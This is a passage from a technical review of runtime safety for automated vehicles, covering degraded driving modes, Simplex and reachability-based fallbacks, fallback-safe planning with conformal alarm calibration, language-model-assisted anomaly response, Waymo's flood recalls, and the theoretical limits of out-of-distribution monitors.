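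Once developers know how conditions affect perception, they can link driving modes to the limits of the ODD. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that Jiang and colleagues (2024) connect ODD monitoring to degraded vehicle behaviour. The aim is to detect an approaching limit and reduce what the car attempts before driving becomes unsafe. If an ODD requires 60 metres of visibility, the car could start slowing when visibility falls to 80 metres. This can provide more lead time than an alarm at the limit, but only for conditions that the developers have listed and that change gradually, such as thickening fog, and not for sudden hazards such as a mattress in the road.

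A degraded mode also needs hardware that still works after the problem occurs. Ferreira and Fallahi's framework, published in November 2026, derives the required hardware from the mode. For each possible fault, developers first decide whether the car must keep driving normally, continue in a degraded mode or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. They then calculate how much of each function remains. For sensing, the framework gives each sensor e a contribution qₑ between 0 and 1 and combines the contributions as

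φ = 1 − Π (1 − qₑ)

where Π multiplies the terms for all the sensors. The contribution qₑ depends on the ODD condition and on whether the sensor still works.

Suppose a lidar contributes 0.8 and a camera 0.5 to detecting obstacles ahead. Together they reach 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, leaving out a normalisation step. Suppose also that pulling over requires 0.4 and driving on slowly requires 0.7. If the lidar fails, the camera's 0.5 is enough for the car to pull over but not to drive on. Developers would have to add a third sensor that contributes at least 0.4 to let the car drive on slowly after the lidar fails.

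A second check repeats the calculation for each area around the car. A car that can still detect the road ahead may have lost its view to the right, so it can't safely pull onto a right-hand shoulder. The mode rule needs a separate alarm for each sensor because the available modes depend on which one failed.

Ferreira and Fallahi applied the framework to a hypothetical vehicle and found 15 combinations of hardware and post-fault mode worth considering. The best design saved 5.55% of the modelled lifecycle cost. The inputs were illustrative, so neither the saving nor the safety thresholds apply to a real car. The formula for φ is only a scoring rule, and they warn that developers have to model correlated weaknesses separately. If fog weakens both the camera and the lidar, a car designed around the failure of one sensor may have no mode left except stopping.

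### Verifying the mode rule

Several of the researchers who built the camera-lidar function monitor also designed a rule for choosing a parcel van's driving mode (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*). The van has four modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. It can trigger an emergency stop by itself, but a remote operator must approve any return to autonomous driving.

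Two onboard checks can trigger the stop. The first counts the lidar points inside a safe zone like the function monitor's and reacts if the count exceeds a threshold. The second measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. The lidar check doesn't need to recognise an object, so it can stop the van for one that no network has learned, provided the lidar receives enough reflections from it.

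In one scenario, a rubbish bin narrows the road and the van stops. The operator looks at the live images and switches to limited autonomous driving, which lowers the speed and reduces the required safety distance so that the van can get past. This mode relaxes one of the van's safety checks, and the operator has to watch the manoeuvre and stop the van if necessary. After passing the bin, the van requests a return to full autonomous driving, and the operator confirms that the road is clear.

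Because the rule is a small state machine, the researchers could use model checking, in which a program searches all reachable states for one that violates a requirement. If it finds one, it lists the steps that lead there. Aniculaesei and colleagues present the method as a way to show that the vehicle is always in one of the four modes and stays safe while control is transferred. The guarantee holds only if delays in the sensors and in the connection to the control centre are negligible. It also covers only the switching between modes, so proving that the stop itself avoids a collision takes a separate fallback planner.

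The team tested the rule on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track in Brunswick, Germany. The full-size vehicle's lidar produced more noise, partly because of sunlight, so they had to filter out points where there was no object and adjust the safe zone. They then drove it towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s and, in a separate test, covered a camera with a translucent bag. The checks triggered the emergency stop in both tests.

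The paper reports that the vehicle requested the emergency stop "1 m before impact". Taken literally, this would be far too late, because braking at 4 m/s² takes 3.1 metres from 5 m/s and 50 metres from 20 m/s. The phrase may mean that the vehicle stopped one metre from the obstacle, but the paper doesn't give the stopping distances needed to confirm this. It also doesn't give false-alarm rates or the number of runs.

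Aniculaesei and colleagues treat every alarm as critical, so the van never chooses a milder mode by itself. They leave less serious failures and a monitor for unfamiliar situations to future work. Their study shows how to make switching between modes predictable but doesn't test how to choose a mode when the danger is unclear. Model checking can't settle that choice either, because a state machine that follows the specification will pass even if the specification assigns the wrong mode to an alarm.

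### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek, as Claims Journal (2026) reports, but nobody was hurt.

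According to the filing, the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water on faster roads. Perception had identified the hazard, but the car drove on cautiously when it should have stopped. A more sensitive monitor would not have corrected that response. Flooding also wasn't strictly an unknown-unsafe situation, since the software could already recognise it.

The filing doesn't explain why the software responded this way. One plausible reason is that most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stopped for every puddle would obstruct traffic. The depth of muddy water is also hard to judge with cameras and lidar. A mode rule can handle this uncertainty by having the car slow down and keep gathering evidence until the last point where it can still stop. If the evidence hasn't shown by then that the water is shallow, the car stops.

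At 40 mph, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, that point is 49 metres before the water if the car can brake at 4 m/s², and 76 metres before it at 2.4 m/s². Slowing down moves the point closer to the water and gives the car more time to decide. The filing omits the car's speed and the distance at which it detected the flood, both of which are needed to calculate how much room it had.

Waymo introduced new restrictions on the day of the incident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD, but in the filing Waymo didn't mention any change to what a car does once it detects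 water.

The interim remedy therefore depended on predicting where floods would occur. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Claims Journal reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that such alerts were only one of its inputs, but didn't answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

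A passenger gave the same newspaper a more worrying account. Her taxi tried to pull over and got stuck in a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it manually. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If so, the car may have failed to detect the water at all, which would be a different fault from the one in the recall. A degraded mode can also take a car into the hazard it is trying to avoid, as happened in the car park. Waymo later said that only one vehicle in Atlanta had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been delayed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

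Waymo suspended service in several cities after the storm. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the suspension to a software patch that didn't work. But the filing describes restrictions on where and when the cars could drive, so the Atlanta incident shows that those restrictions were too weak, not that a fix to how the cars respond to water failed.

The following month, a recall over motorway construction zones did change the response. The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* includes software that recognises the zones better, gives them priority over other motorway hazards and reduces speed when the car detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available there. It began resuming motorway service on 25 June.

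Waymo was still developing the final remedy for the flood recall when it filed its report. On 11 May, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the report lacked a description of the remedy and that Waymo had to submit an amended version. It is unclear whether Waymo has since produced a final remedy.

Waymo paused service in San Francisco on 18 November after several robotaxis caused traffic jams during a storm. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the cars could not navigate flooded streets. Cars that correctly stop in front of deep water can block a street just like cars stranded in it, so we can't tell from the traffic jams alone whether Waymo has corrected its cars' response to flooding.

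## Fallback planners and what they guarantee

A mode rule can require a stop, but the car can stop only if it has enough road left. Fallback planners therefore restrict normal driving, even before any alarm, so that the car always has a safe maneuver available.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which engineers don't have to verify, drives most of the time, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. Switching logic hands over to the verified controller while it can still keep the car safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. Using the verified controller all the time would be safe, but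 it usually drives worse, so the difficulty is switching as late as possible while it can still keep the car safe.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the limit precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints, for instance that the car isn't touching anything. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the trusted controller can keep the car inside that same set from then on. If the trusted controller simply brakes at deceleration a, and the state consists of the distance s to a stationary obstacle and the speed v, the recoverable set is

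{ (s, v) : s ≥ v²/(2a) }

A taxi driving at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a lorry, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the taxi needs 50 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

The switching logic also needs a margin because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the taxi could cover 2 metres before the next check and need another metre to brake. The logic must therefore switch at 53 metres.

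### Computing where the car could end up

Few recoverable sets have such a simple formula once steering, tyre grip and other traffic come in. Reachability analysis instead computes every state the car could reach within T seconds:

Reach(T) = { ψ(x₀, u, d, t) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, d ∈ D, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

Here ψ is the state after t seconds, starting from x₀, with control command u and disturbance d. The sets X₀, U and D contain all possible values of x₀, u and d. The car is safe for the next T seconds if Reach(T) doesn't overlap the set of unsafe states.

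Suppose the taxi's position is uncertain by 0.5 metres, its speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, and its acceleration is between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². After two seconds it will be between 37.5 and 42.5 metres ahead. An obstacle 42 metres ahead therefore makes the check fail, even though the taxi's most likely position is 40 metres ahead.

Musau and colleagues ran such a check on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, their software projected the complex controller's latest command forward and covered the reachable states with boxes. If a box touched an obstacle, the edge of the track or the reachable set of another car, the trusted controller took over. The boxes are slightly too large, so the check can reject a safe command. When time allowed, the software repeated the calculation with half the step size to make the boxes tighter. It assumed that other cars would keep their speed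 and direction, which is wrong when a car brakes suddenly.

The horizon T also has to be long enough. With a two-second horizon, an obstacle 45 metres ahead of the taxi passes the check, but the taxi needs 50 metres to stop. For a stationary obstacle, T has to be at least v/(2a), which is 2.5 seconds here, plus a margin.

A fallback system also has to wait before handing control back. Musau and colleagues' complex controller had to issue safe commands for 1.5 seconds before it could drive again. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot waited 12.45 seconds before it switched back to its learned controller, and it lost that controller's better performance in the meantime.

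### Planning the escape route along with the normal one

Simplex needs to know where the car is and what surrounds it, which is a problem if the perception network supplies that information. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a planner for vehicles whose network can fail. MPC stands for model predictive control, a method that plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first move and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

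1. Developers choose how much perception error normal driving has to tolerate. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the researchers allowed an error of 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees in heading.
2. Developers define a recovery set, which contains states where the vehicle can stay safe without the network. A stopped aircraft is in this set because it can stay put without seeing anything.
3. At each time step, the planner optimises a normal route and a recovery route. The recovery route may use only measurements that don't come from the network, such as speed. It has to stay safe for every tolerated error and expected disturbance, and end in the recovery set.
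4. The two routes have to share their first move, and the vehicle makes that move.
5. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next time step, the vehicle follows the recovery route it has already planned. Otherwise, the planner starts again from step 3.

Let X be the set of safe states, X_R the recovery set and Rₖ all the states the vehicle could be in after k steps of the recovery route. The planner then has to satisfy

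Rₖ ⊆ X for k = 0 to T
R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R
first normal move = first recovery move

Suppose the fog taxi's network reports 60 metres of clear road, and the recovery route is to brake in lane. If the taxi keeps its speed for another 0.1 seconds, it will have 58 metres left, which is enough to stop. If the network reports 51 metres, waiting that long would leave 49, too few to stop, so the planner has to brake now even though no alarm has sounded. The planner also can't accelerate to 25 m/s on a clear stretch shorter than 78 metres.

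In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. The researchers' planner slowed the drone until it found a recovery route to the far side, and only then let the drone cross. A planner that looked for an escape only after the camera failed had to crash-land the drone on the road.

### What the theorem promises

The main theorem states that the vehicle never violates its safety constraints, before or after the alarm, and that a recovery route is available at every step until the alarm. It needs these assumptions:

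- The model of the vehicle's motion is correct, and disturbances such as wind stay within known limits.
- The measurements for the recovery route are always accurate.
- The vehicle can stay in the recovery set using those measurements alone.
- A recovery route exists at the start, and the monitor isn't already raising an alarm.
- The perception error stays within the tolerance at every step before the alarm.

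The planner can't meet the last condition without a monitor that reacts no later than the first intolerable error. If the monitor takes two seconds to react, the taxi may travel 40 metres on false information, and the theorem no longer applies. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such planners, calls for monitors that intervene before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

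### Calibrating the alarm on recorded faults

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, the family of methods behind the betting monitors described earlier. Their method needs recordings of faults because it limits missed faults, while the betting monitors limit false alarms.

The developers carry out many calibration runs and note the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the perception error exceeds the tolerance. Let n be the number of runs with such a fault, and m the number of those scores that are higher than the current one. Leaving aside a random rule for ties, the monitor raises an alarm if

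(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.09, the alarm sounds when the current score is higher than at least nine of the 99. Taking only one score per run avoids the correlation between successive frames, because the runs are independent.

The chance that the monitor stays silent up to and including the first fault is then limited:

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′)

The first two terms add up to 10% in the example. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of faults in the calibration runs, P, and the distribution in actual use, P′. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If 30% of the faults on the road are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, TV is at least 0.3 and the limit rises from 10% to at least 40%. Developers can't measure TV without examples of the new faults, so the formula gives no useful limit for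 an unknown-unsafe situation.

A stricter limit on the miss rate also requires more recorded faults. Developers need at least ten for a limit of 10% and at least 10,000 for a limit of one in 10,000. The method does not limit false alarms. If the score were pure noise, the monitor in the example would still meet its 10% limit by raising an alarm on about 91% of ordinary frames.

The researchers tested the whole system in a flight simulator. They had trained the aircraft's perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. In an earlier demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. With the fallback, they used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed within every limit tested, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit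 of 5%. At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would have failed without it.

These are strong results, but the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so TV is zero. The experiment confirms the guarantee for foreseen conditions but doesn't show how the monitor would perform in others. The planner also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

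### Keeping several options open while a language model decides

Stopping works for an aircraft on an empty runway, but other hazards call for different responses. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presented AESOP, which uses a small language model to detect anomalies and a large one to select the response.

An object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects. The small model converts that list into a vector, which the monitor compares with vectors from past operation. The monitor raises an alarm if the similarity is lower than for 95% of the past scenes. This threshold is a plain percentile and has no conformal guarantee. After an alarm, the large model receives a description of the scene and either dismisses the alarm or picks one of several prepared responses. On a real drone, an unfamiliar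 keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the large model correctly let the drone continue landing.

The large model takes seconds to answer, and by then some responses may no longer be possible. AESOP therefore keeps all the recovery routes identical until the latest time the answer could arrive. In practice, this slows the vehicle down after an alarm. In 500 simulated drone flights with a 1.5-second allowance for the delay, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the large model had chosen. A version of fallback-safe MPC that did not allow for the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for a route only after the danger was recognised succeeded in 15%.

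The planner's guarantee covers only reaching the chosen area, so the 100% doesn't mean that the choice was always right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones, though later models may do better.

For driving, Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, using the CARLA simulator. The scenes included objects that a car could misread, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The best text-based monitor caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, but it received a correct list of objects from the simulator. A monitor based on CLIP's image vectors caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. When its stored images came only from other routes, false alarms rose to 57%, because it reacted to harmless differences in scenery.

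### Finding a new place to stop

AESOP can choose only among predefined recovery areas, whereas FORTRESS (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*) finds new ones. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. After an alarm, object detectors report what surrounds each point on a possible route, and a text model flags the point if that description is unusually close in meaning to one of the dangers. The planner then looks for a route that avoids the flagged points.

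In simulated drone landings in CARLA, FORTRESS found and followed a safe route in more than 90% of cases. The failures occurred when every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues also flew it on a small drone. Their road-vehicle tests used only synthetic written scenes, in which the best text model recognised 83% of dangerous descriptions and 98% of safe ones. FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm. It also plans only towards fixed places, so it can't yet merge into moving traffic, for example.

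A follow-up paper, *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), applied the approach to a real harbour vessel. The system drew numbered paths across open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model chose one of them or chose to stay in place. In 40 scenes with hazards such as fires and divers' flags, people judged 68% of the model's choices acceptable, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard and 45% for always staying in place. The margins of error overlap because there were so few scenes. The vessel then completed five live runs, although the researchers triggered the alarms by hand.

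The delays would be much harder to absorb on a road:

| Step | Time | Distance at 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP: list objects and check for an anomaly | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| AESOP: choose a response with GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| AESOP: choose a response with GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 378 m |
| FORTRESS: find places to land, before any alarm | 5.8 s | 116 m |
| FORTRESS: check for dangers after an alarm | 0.01 s | 0.2 m |
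| FORTRESS: plan the route after an alarm | 1.3 s | 26 m |
| Harbour vessel: choose a path | about 30 s | 600 m |

FORTRESS runs its slow steps in advance, which is the more promising approach for a car. But a taxi would have to look for stopping places well over 100 metres ahead, or it would pass them before FORTRESS returned a result.

Two newer designs are for driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows the Simplex pattern. It predicts the results of each command and rejects any that would make the car unsafe or prevent it from finishing its trip. After a rejection, it falls back to slower driving in lane. *AutoAgent0* (2026) has a vision-language model select recovery manoeuvres and verifies each one before the car carries it out. If none passes, the car brakes, but the braking doesn't have to pass the same check, so the assurance is weakest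 in these situations.

The tests of fallback-safe MPC, AESOP and FORTRESS used simulators and small drones, and Musau and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale racing car. The parcel-van researchers tested a full-size vehicle, but its fallback was an emergency stop without a planned recovery route.

### When the fallback needs the failing network

A reachability check can only compare the car's path with obstacles that the perception network has reported. If the network misses a lorry, the check finds no overlap and the complex controller keeps driving. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) likewise objects that safety checks on planners take their input from the perception system they are supposed to guard against. *Perception Simplex* (2022) attempts to extend verifiable collision avoidance to faults in obstacle detection.

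Fallbacks differ in how much they depend on the perception network. Driving more slowly in lane requires the positions of the lane and the other vehicles, which often come from the same cameras. Braking in lane requires only the brakes and a speed measurement, but whether the car stops short of an obstacle depends on what the network reported before the alarm. AESOP and FORTRESS rely on lists of detected objects, so neither can account for an object the detector missed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that use AI, warns that a shared sensing, model or timing failure can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback.

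The fog taxi's planner treats the road as clear, so it always finds room for a recovery route and doesn't slow down. If the alarm comes after five seconds, the taxi brakes as planned and still hits the lorry. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the perception error exceeds the tolerance before the alarm. A radar or a simple count of lidar points could shorten the stretch the planner treats as clear, provided the fog doesn't hide the lorry from that sensor too.

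## Do monitors flag dangerous scenes or only unusual ones?

Fallback-safe planning works only if the monitor raises its alarm no later than the first serious perception error. Many monitors measure something else, namely how much an input differs from the training data. They help only as far as unfamiliar scenes are also the ones that the perception network gets wrong. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. The table shows what a perfect novelty monitor would do, meaning one that flags every unfamiliar scene and no familiar one:

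| | Perception is correct | Perception is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | A car brakes ahead on a clear day, and the network detects it. *No alarm, and none needed* | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars on an ordinary street, and the network misses her. *No alarm, although the car needs one* |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | A network trained in summer meets people in thick winter coats and detects them all. *False alarm* | An overturned lorry blocks the lane, and the network labels it as road. *Correct alarm* |

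The winter coats and the overturned lorry come from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, which lists both as threats to perception.

The missed pedestrian is the most worrying case because the scene is familiar, so even a perfectly accurate novelty score would be low. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that a network failed to learn despite having training images of it, and that case can belong in the same cell. The green light with a police officer outside the cropped image belongs there too.

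A perception error isn't always dangerous. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so a network trained on it can't label a dog correctly. If it labels the dog "person", the car brakes anyway, but if it labels the dog "road", the car may hit it. A car can also detect a hazard and still drive into it, as a Waymo car did with a flood in San Antonio. Most studies of monitors count perception errors, which are easier to measure than danger.

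### What a perfect novelty monitor would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a network's errors even a perfect novelty monitor would miss. They paired each of three familiar collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained classes that the network didn't know, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool a network. With two network architectures, this gave 54 combinations. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect monitor and count the errors it caught.

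For unknown classes, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked. Many of its alarms in those tests were unnecessary because the network had classified the unfamiliar image correctly.

The share of errors a novelty monitor misses depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. One of the networks misclassified 6.3% of familiar images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of unknown classes, which the network always gets wrong. A perfect novelty monitor misses 630 of the 10,630 errors, or 6%. If the test contains only 100 images of unknown classes, it misses 630 of 730, or 86%. A car on its usual routes is closer to the second mix. But if the network misclassified only 0.1% of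 familiar images, the monitor would miss 10 of 110 errors. A novelty monitor is therefore most useful with a network that is very reliable on familiar roads.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on how well they flagged unfamiliar images and how well they flagged errors, and the two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which checks whether the network's internal activity stays within the ranges recorded during training, caught the largest share of errors but wasn't the best at flagging unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a monitor by how well it flags unfamiliar images may therefore pick one that misses more errors.

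The researchers recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. They also suggest fitting monitors only to training images that the network classifies correctly, so that its known mistakes don't count as normal. Fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box this way raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were correct did not change.

### Three monitors on a runway approach

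Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same task, finding the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the detector got 20.2% of the images wrong.

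The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the ODD. The second compared four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with the training images. The third compared the detector's logits with the ranges they had taken for correct detections in training. The published rates give these shares:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Alarms that were errors |
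|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Detector's logits | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 20% of images, and an alarm from the image-property monitor barely changed the chance of an error. The logit monitor was clearly better, since its alarm nearly doubled that chance.

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught slightly fewer errors, 41%. Dario and colleagues present the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The monitors did catch partly different errors, but three monitors that rejected images at random would also have caught more together than alone.

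In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur to the images. In the thickest fog, the detector got 29% of the images wrong. The image-property monitor flagged 95% of these images, including nearly all the errors, but the detector had been right on 70% of the flagged images. With the strongest noise, the detector got 82% of the images wrong, and the monitor flagged every image. The monitor therefore flagged images nearly as often in the thickest fog, which the detector handled fairly well, as in the strongest noise, which it could not handle.

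The logit monitor had the opposite weakness. It caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. It depends on the detector's own output, which the noise had also corrupted.

For cars, the pattern in these results matters more than the exact percentages, because a street can contain dozens of road users while each landing image contains one runway. The same strict standard would therefore count far more street frames as errors. The image-property monitor was also deliberately simple, and stronger novelty scores may predict errors better. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in fog or noise because such disturbances are rare in practice, but that argument is weaker for a car in a region where rain or fog is common. Even for aircraft, they conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

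### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

Real novelty monitors also miss unfamiliar objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because a classifier only needs to learn the features that separate its training classes, and those features may not separate an unfamiliar object from a familiar one.

Researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The network had not needed to distinguish dogs from cats during training, so its features for the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a network that has learned to separate cars from road may lack the features that distinguish a grey metal sheet from asphalt.

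Scores based on the network's confidence can miss strange objects and flag ordinary but crowded images. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores also indicated low confidence for familiar images that contained several kinds of object, because more than one label could be correct.

Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues estimated how well any monitor could separate familiar from unfamiliar images by training a classifier on the features of both, which a real monitor couldn't do. Even with a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC stayed more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a difficult set. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, which is a slight overstatement because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have separated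 the images better.

### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

Theory shows how much any novelty monitor has to assume. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies learning methods that receive only familiar examples. It defines detection as learnable if one method approaches the best possible monitor as the examples accumulate, for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar data and any share of unfamiliar inputs.

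Let α be that share, R_in(h) the error rate of monitor h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Learning is possible only if

min over h of [ (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h) ] = (1 − α)·min R_in(h) + α·min R_out(h)

The right-hand side of the condition is zero because it allows a different monitor for each kind of input. A monitor that never raises an alarm is always right on familiar inputs, and one that always raises an alarm is always right on unfamiliar inputs. The left-hand side requires one monitor for both. Suppose a faint dark patch in fog is sometimes a shadow, which is familiar, and sometimes a lost tyre, which isn't. If the two produce identical images, no monitor can be right about both, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. The best response to the patch depends on how common lost tyres are, and training data without lost tyres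 contain no information about that.

A monitor sometimes cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, even if they never look the same as familiar ones. A finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and each gap could contain either a harmless variation or something new. Fang and colleagues prove that this makes detection unlearnable for monitors of limited complexity if they can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. In ordinary machine learning, limited complexity is normally enough to make learning possible.

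When normal and unusual inputs don't overlap, monitors built from fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but even a 100-by-100-pixel image in pure black and white has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 3,011 digits, so no training set could come close to covering them.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are only finitely many familiar distributions, detection is learnable only if one monitor can be nearly optimal on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that could accompany them. Detection can also be learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere. *On the Learnability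 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold, so a better way to set the threshold would not solve the problem.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more hopeful. It confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with arbitrarily complex monitors and no fixed limit on the number of examples. But if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, a monitor can raise an alarm for any input further than τ from every training example. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if there is no overlap and the probability density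 of either kind of data changes smoothly enough.

However, the rule needs a great many examples, because a region described by ten features, each with ten distinguishable values, has ten billion cells. Perception networks use hundreds of features. Unlike a mattress, which may be far from every training example, the lost tyre in fog is close to at least one.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee of detecting hazards about which developers have assumed nothing, and unknown-unsafe situations would require such a guarantee. They don't show that any particular monitor fails on the road. They also concern only whether an input is unfamiliar, so even a learnable monitor would not flag the missed pedestrian on the ordinary street.

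### Anomalies that somebody chose

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that monitors may do well on benchmarks because the test data have convenient properties. One likely reason is that people choose the anomalies, so they are known hazards, and other researchers then design their methods for similar objects. SAFe's false-alarm rate of 0.04% on road obstacles is good evidence about similar obstacles but weak evidence about unknown-unsafe situations.

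In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know the hazard in advance. They ran 24 monitors on the same nine kinds of unfamiliar data that Guérin and colleagues used, with each kind as the target in turn. They set the alarm threshold in four ways: using familiar images alone, familiar images with examples of the target, familiar images with examples of the other eight kinds, or all of these together.

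Dang and colleagues found that thresholds worked best when set with familiar images and examples of the target anomaly, and they conclude that developers can't expect comparable results without such examples. Studies that split one set of anomalies into a tuning half and a test half give the monitor this advantage. For an unforeseen hazard, setting the threshold with familiar images alone worked better than adding the other eight kinds of anomaly. A larger collection of odd objects therefore doesn't necessarily help a monitor detect a new one. The study compares the approaches mainly by rank, which doesn't show how many detections a car would lose, and it used small images rather than driving scenes.

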